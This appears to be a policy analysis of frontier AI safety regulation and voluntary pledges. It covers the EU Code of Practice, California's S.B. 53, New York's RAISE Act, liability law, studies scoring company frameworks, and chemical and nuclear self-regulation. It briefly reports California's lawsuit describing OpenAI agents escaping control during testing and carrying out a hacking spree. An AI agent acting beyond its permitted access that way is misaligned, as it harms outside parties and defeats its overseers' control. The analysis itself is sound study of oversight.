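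Outside evaluation was one of the most disputed subjects. CSIS reports that companies thought requiring it went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators but makes exceptions for a model similar to one already considered safe, and for a developer that can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are so scarce.

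A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission then mostly checks whether the company follows the Code, and takes the company's commitments into account when setting any fine. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way and can expect more questions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta declined, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. The Act's four duties still apply to any Meta model above the threshold, whereas a purely voluntary pledge would not have bound Meta once it refused to sign.

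The Commission promised to be patient with signatories in the first year if they acted in good faith. Its AI Office was due to gain the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers that break the rules. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond, so a fine in the first few months was unlikely. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

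### How company practice became law

California's legislators acknowledged that S.B. 53 built on existing company practice. Its findings state that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's RAISE Act contains almost the same passage. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", as quoted in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

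CSIS found that the state bills closest to industry practice passed, while the most demanding ones failed. Companies also tried to influence the wording of the bills directly. Anthropic published a model transparency framework for legislators while the states were debating their bills. Unlike every other framework in CSIS's comparison, it left out security measures. CSIS doubts that American states simply copied Europe, noting that the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups advised on most of the texts. Bengio, for example, supported California's S.B. 1047 before he worked on the EU Code.

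This process makes a law easier to pass and reduces the chance that it will demand something impossible. It also means that the strongest proposals tend to disappear:

| Proposal | Where it appeared | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to shut a model down completely | S.B. 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and none of the newer state bills CSIS studied revived it |
| Identity checks on customers who rent large computing clusters | S.B. 1047 | Lost with the veto |
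| Fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | S.B. 1047 | S.B. 53 has a flat limit of $1 million |
| A ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | S.B. 1047 and the first RAISE Act | Lost in California with the veto; New York removed it |
| Outside audits | Drafts of S.B. 53 and RAISE | Both states removed them; Illinois adopted them |
| Whistleblower protection | Early RAISE bill | New York removed it |

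For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, S.B. 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm, a hundred times S.B. 53's limit. S.B. 1047 would also have covered companies that provide computing power. CSIS reports that even many European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome.

Newsom objected in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which uses the same computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from most duties. His objection was fair, but S.B. 53 does little to address it beyond requiring officials to review the definitions each year.

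Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment became law on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. One difference is the 72-hour deadline. Large developers must also register with the new office, disclose their main owners and share the office's running costs.

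### Negligence and industry custom

Voluntary practice can also become binding without a new statute, because courts often compare a company accused of negligence with its peers. The person suing must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. If five of six leading developers gave outside testers early access to their models and the sixth did not, someone injured by the sixth developer's model could use the difference as evidence that it failed to take reasonable care.

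Custom is only evidence of reasonable care, though. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners liable, because an entire trade may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

Some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. A developer that did so could point to its rivals' conduct in its defense, but a court might decide that all of them had been unreasonable. A company's own framework can also be evidence against it, showing that it knew about a danger and how to reduce it. This gives companies another reason to publish vague frameworks.

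Negligence law has serious limits for governing frontier AI. It mostly applies after someone has been hurt, and it may be hard to prove that one missing test caused an attack that also involved a criminal. Florida's case against OpenAI could show how courts will treat some of these problems. The state sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to the public, with negligence among its claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

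A safety framework could also limit a developer's liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless would then escape liability by publishing these documents. S.B. 53, by contrast, leaves all of a company's other legal duties in place.

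### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office had opened an investigation after the incident and served a subpoena on 30 September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither was written for AI. Xinhua doesn't mention S.B. 53 as a ground, although the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices generally lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

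Bonta argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta also says that the company misled the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

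If those numbers are right, the state learned about far more incidents than OpenAI had volunteered to the public. But the legal power to demand information still has limits. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

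OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is a weak defence if the safeguards were inadequate, for the same reason that the tug owners lost. The second could matter more, because the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, and the company will say it has already changed them.

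An old consumer law could cost OpenAI far more than S.B. 53 would. California is seeking up to $2,500 under it for each violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the 53 or so incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, the maximum would be about $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts before. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million over its pelvic mesh implants after a judge counted misleading marketing materials individually.

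The outcome of the nuisance claim seems harder to predict. Such a claim succeeded in California against former makers of lead paint, who eventually settled for $305 million, but that paint was already in people's homes, whereas much of the danger in this case lies in what OpenAI's agents might do next.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. The order also set up a task force to sue states and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

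A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress can override it by statute, or a court can rule that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In March 2026 the White House therefore asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws, but no such framework has become law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's executive order, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. The order's threat to state funding may still discourage undecided states.

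The three states have prepared for a federal law. Each lets a developer meet the state's incident reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its whole Act, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

### China's rules

China has no single AI statute, but it controls the release of public chatbots more directly than any American state. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Technical guidance from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and a refusal rate of at least 95%. Many of the tests concern political content, along with discrimination, privacy and other harms. The measures don't cover a model that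 a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they largely wouldn't apply to an accident inside a laboratory, like the one at OpenAI.

### Cost, rigidity and fragmentation

The main argument for law is that it binds companies that would never sign a voluntary pledge, as well as those that would sign one and later change their minds. Law can also give employees rights against their employer and give officials a right to information. It can help a developer that wants to be careful, because its rivals have to bear the same costs.

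Critics object that compliance is expensive and favours large companies, which can afford lawyers. The objection is weak against these state laws, though it would be strong against a law that covered every startup. If an Illinois audit cost $1 million, the smallest company required to buy one would spend at most 0.2% of its annual revenue on it. The EU's rules have no revenue threshold, so a small European developer with a very capable model has better grounds to object.

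The second objection is that technology changes faster than statutes. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that New York mostly asks developers to demonstrate that they have considered the risks, without prescribing how. The computing threshold is the most rigid part and could become outdated if models trained with less computing power become equally dangerous. Otherwise, these laws may well be too flexible. California requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its risk thresholds, yet xAI's current framework defines none. A case against a company with such a vague framework would show how much the duty to have one requires in practice.

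Fragmentation is a more serious concern, because a developer could eventually face 50 different state laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". So far, however, the states have mostly copied one another. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in all three laws, which define a frontier model and a critical incident in almost identical words. A developer that reported critical incidents within 72 hours would meet the standard deadline in all three states. Legislators estimate that these states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could afford to avoid them.

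A good federal law would be better than three state ones, since it would cover the whole country and could draw on classified information. But the White House proposal would override existing state laws with a lighter framework. If that framework did not require incident reports or include penalties, it would give developers a single set of rules but remove most of the protection the public has now.

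## Evidence on whether pledges and laws change what developers do

A pledge or law works if it changes what developers do. Nobody can observe what developers would have done without it, and outsiders see little of what they actually do because most safety work happens inside the companies. Researchers have therefore mostly scored what developers publish. These scores are good evidence of which companies document their promises, but much weaker evidence of what a pledge or law caused.

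### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough study of an AI pledge, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen companies that signed the eight White House commitments of 2023. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 363 (about 76%), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

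OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), just ahead of Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple came last with 4 (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.3% in the results of both versions of their paper, but 54% in the abstract of the conference version.

The commitment to protect model weights shows how the scoring works. It has three indicators, so a company can score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%:

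| Company | Secures its weights | Has a programme to detect insider threats | Limits access to staff who need it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| The other eleven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points for weight protection, which matches the 17% average in the study's abstract but not the 22.9% in its results section. The figures differ because Palantir gets all three points in the score tables but none in the text. Weight protection is the worst-performing commitment on either figure.

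A score of zero can mean that a company doesn't do something, that it does it without saying so, or that the researchers didn't find the right page. Wang and colleagues count all three as failures. They argue that companies control what they publish and that a public promise deserves public proof, but they acknowledge that only the sixth commitment promised public reports. The rule is fair for that commitment but harsher on weight protection, because a careful company may not want to describe its defences to thieves. However, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

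The scoring can also be generous. Anthropic got all four points for marking AI-generated pictures and sound because its models produce neither. Without that commitment, it would have 20 of 26 points, or 77% instead of 80%. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for this commitment, although only eight made models that generate pictures or sound. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

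More basically, a company's documents can omit what matters most. According to California, for example, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents, so no study of public documents could have counted the rest.

### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because all six Forum members are among the seven July signatories.

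The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which both signed later. One company is not much evidence, particularly since Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Still, its score doesn't suggest that signing early made a difference by itself.

A likelier explanation is that the White House first approached the companies leading the field, which already had more safety staff and had adopted some of the practices. OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that described testing by outside experts in March 2023, four months before it signed the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused that testing. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

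Forum members score higher partly because the scoring awards points for membership. Amazon and Anthropic each earned two points just for being members, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. If all six members lost those two points, their average would fall from 74% to 68%, still far above 41%. Membership points therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The rest could reflect the Forum's help or the kind of company that joins.

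To test whether the pledge changed what companies do, researchers would need to score signatories and similar companies that never signed, both just before July 2023 and a year or more later. If the signatories improved much more than the others, the pledge would be a plausible cause. Wang and colleagues have no earlier scores and no scores for companies that didn't sign. They recommend that future signatories report their progress after about six months, partly to make clear what they changed.

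### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to study because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a set date. Twenty companies had signed by December 2025, and twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

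The pledge doesn't explain all twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first ones before the Seoul summit. The other nine developers published theirs afterwards, and the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. For example, xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. This is probably the best evidence so far that a voluntary pledge changed what frontier developers did, although it only shows that they published documents.

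The documents often fell short of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). Ten months later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, meaning the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds were the main point of the exercise, but fewer than half of the twenty signatories had a framework that set them. Only seven frameworks included a plan to bring out a model's full abilities during tests.

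### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth none.

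| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

Four of the eight companies graded both times did worse in the summer, and only Meta did better. Some of this could be due to changes in the index, which gained one new reviewer and new indicators on safety incidents and military use. The institute also campaigns on the subject, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised. That is a conflict of interest, but one indicator probably has little effect on the ranking.

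Whether a developer had signed a pledge was a poor guide to its grade. Mistral is subject to EU law and signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, but it came last and still had not published a safety framework sixteen months after the Seoul deadline. Meta improved despite refusing to sign the Code, while xAI got worse despite signing the Code's safety chapter. These grades do not prove that the EU's rules fail, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the power to fine developers was due to begin.

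The reviewers found that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The two trends are compatible because the laws require companies to publish a framework, but not to include a promise to pause.

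### Compliance with S.B. 53 and the EU Code

Nobody seems to have published an independent review of whether frontier developers comply with California's S.B. 53 or the EU Code, though existing studies cover parts of the question.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Regulators could use the results to look for gaps, but the criteria are based on good risk management rather than the text of either law, so a framework could score badly and still be legal.

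*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how model publishers on Hugging Face refer to the EU AI Act. Of 1,394 documentation pages that mentioned the Act, 1,128 (81%) mostly just stated who was responsible for complying, without explaining how. Most of these publishers are not frontier developers, and the study covered only English text. A publisher can also comply without naming the Act, for example by posting a summary of its training data. The result gives some reason for concern about the documentation of open models, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google.

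In spring 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a questionnaire that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law already imposed one. OpenAI may have been describing only its own voluntary policies. Anthropic, by contrast, had a public document explaining how staff identify a reportable incident, who takes charge of it, and how the company meets the legal deadlines.

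### Before and after January 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks by the time S.B. 53 took effect, so the law could not increase the number of leading American developers that had one. Counting those developers before and after the law would show no effect, even if the law had greatly improved the frameworks or stopped companies from withdrawing them.

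The law led to new documents. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. Anthropic's document names the law it is meant to satisfy and closely copies parts of its wording, so the law almost certainly prompted it. It is harder to tell whether anyone at Anthropic now works differently or whether the company just wrote down what it was already doing.

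S.B. 53 also requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined whether readers can tell from a company's explanation what it changed. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, traced individual commitments through twelve revisions, and compared each change with what the company said about it.

Zhu counted 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with an explanation. Readers could not properly identify 252 of them (64%) from the explanations. This strict count includes changes that companies mentioned only vaguely, for instance by saying they had made a group of requirements less prescriptive. Companies did not mention 118 changes (30%) at all. Google DeepMind, for example, said it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it removed a number from one of them. The old threshold for automated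 AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one refers only to "historical rates".

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the strict measure, companies did not disclose 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

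Zhu then compared revisions from before and after S.B. 53 took effect. The company rows below come from the study's counts for each revision, again by the strict measure:

| | Changes not properly disclosed, before 2026 | Changes not properly disclosed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All revisions with an explanation | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Anthropic | 44 of 79 (56%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 (75%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |

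Disclosure got slightly worse overall after the law began, but the companies differ between the two periods. OpenAI appears only in the first, while Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the second. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions in both, and their disclosure moved in opposite directions. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions, which seems right. The law hasn't visibly made companies more open about their changes, but there are too few revisions to show that it has failed.

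It might fail, though, because a company can write a good justification for changing its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but it didn't do so for the February 2026 revision that dropped its promise to pause.

Zhu's figures also depend heavily on Claude models, which helped with the first round of coding and did all the checks on it. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but matched it much more closely on whether the company had mentioned the change at all. The 30% figure is therefore probably more reliable than the 64%.

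xAI's case could test how California enforces the law. Zhu found no explanation for any of its revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. It came six months after S.B. 53 began to require a justification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the company may have given its reasons somewhere else or may treat a different document as its legal framework. The attorney general could find out by asking.

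### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

The timing of reports on new models would be a better test of whether laws change what developers do than the wording of their frameworks. When no law required a report at release, companies did not reliably publish one with the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before its model card, and xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report, which it published the next month. S.B. 53 now requires a report when a large developer releases a new frontier model. Anyone could count the days between release and report for every major model since 2024 and check whether the delay shrank in 2026.

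Attributing even a clear improvement to a law requires a comparison group. Suppose the companies covered by S.B. 53 published on time for 60% of their models before the law and 90% after it. The law might have caused this 30-percentage-point rise, but so might public alarm about Anthropic's Mythos or new rules in Europe. If similar companies not covered by the law went from 50% to 70% over the same period, a general trend probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 points, and the law for about 10.

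Hardly any similar companies are exempt from California's law and available for comparison. Nearly all the leading American developers are large enough to be covered, while Chinese and European developers face different laws and serve different customers. The law's effect also has no clear start date. The governor signed the bill in September 2025 and Anthropic had its new framework ready in December, so some of the effect came before the law was in force. The EU's duties for the same companies had begun only a few months earlier, which makes the effects of the two laws hard to separate.

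A before-and-after comparison can show when a practice began. It best supports the claim that a law caused the practice when the practice starts close to a legal deadline, follows the wording of the statute and does not appear where the statute doesn't apply. Anthropic's compliance framework meets the first two conditions. Too few cases are known to compare the most important decisions, such as whether to delay a dangerous model. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but nobody outside the company knows whether S.B. 53 influenced the decision.

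### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Older industries have had much more time to produce evidence. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In the late 1980s, the main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and worker safety. Members assessed their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that did badly.

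In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. A federal law required plants to report their toxic chemical releases every year, so the researchers could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size, industry and the toxicity of its emissions. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than similar companies. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

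Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later compared members' plants with closely matched plants outside the programme. They estimated that taking part raised toxic air pollution by about 16%, even though members had promised to pollute less. Membership may have reassured regulators and neighbours who would otherwise have pressed for improvements.

Emissions fell across the industry in those years, so a report on members alone could have made Responsible Care look successful. Studies that score only the signatories of an AI pledge can mislead in the same way.

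AI pledges differ from the chemical industry's programme, and some of the differences favour AI pledges. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public, so a company that did very little could go unnoticed. Frontier developers are few and attract constant attention. The companies that joined Responsible Care were also the more polluting ones, perhaps because they needed a better reputation more, whereas the first companies to sign the White House commitments were probably more careful than average.

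Other differences weaken the case for AI pledges. Chemical companies already had to obey pollution laws, which limited the damage when the voluntary programme achieved little. AI also has no equivalent of the emissions register. Benzene emissions can be measured in tonnes and compared across plants, but nobody can measure how close an AI developer came to a catastrophe. King and Lenox could judge the voluntary programme only because the law required companies to report their emissions. The incident reports that California now collects might eventually serve a similar purpose, but the state plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so researchers won't be able to compare companies.

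### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Self-regulation seems to have worked much better in American nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies running nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each site roughly every two years. It gives the plant a confidential rating, and chief executives learn at an annual meeting how they compare with one another. The industry's insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums, so companies pay more for insurance when their plants are rated badly.

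In the early 1980s, the average American reactor shut down automatically several times a year, usually because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s the average was below once a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but we can't tell how much, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and every operator joined INPO, which left no outsiders for comparison.

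The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years during the 1980s without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees (1994), who recounts the case in *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of INPO, argues that the industry's self-regulation depended on the NRC's power in the background. But INPO and the NRC both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten nearly all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

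An AI developer that ignored a bad audit under the White House Accord would face no regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nuclear plants need a federal licence to operate, but no American law requires one for frontier models. The export directive of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline, but it was not part of an established process for enforcing safety standards.

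The nuclear companies also had less reason to keep secrets from one another. Most were regional monopolies at the time, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by showing one in Georgia how to prevent a leak, whereas OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers and researchers. Reactors also change slowly enough to be inspected every two years, but inspections that far apart would miss several generations of AI models.

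American nuclear operators also have a direct financial interest in how safely the others run their plants, because the Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if an accident at any one costs more than its own insurance covers. An accident at one AI developer might bring its rivals stricter laws or lost customers, but they would not have to pay its victims, though legislators could require this.
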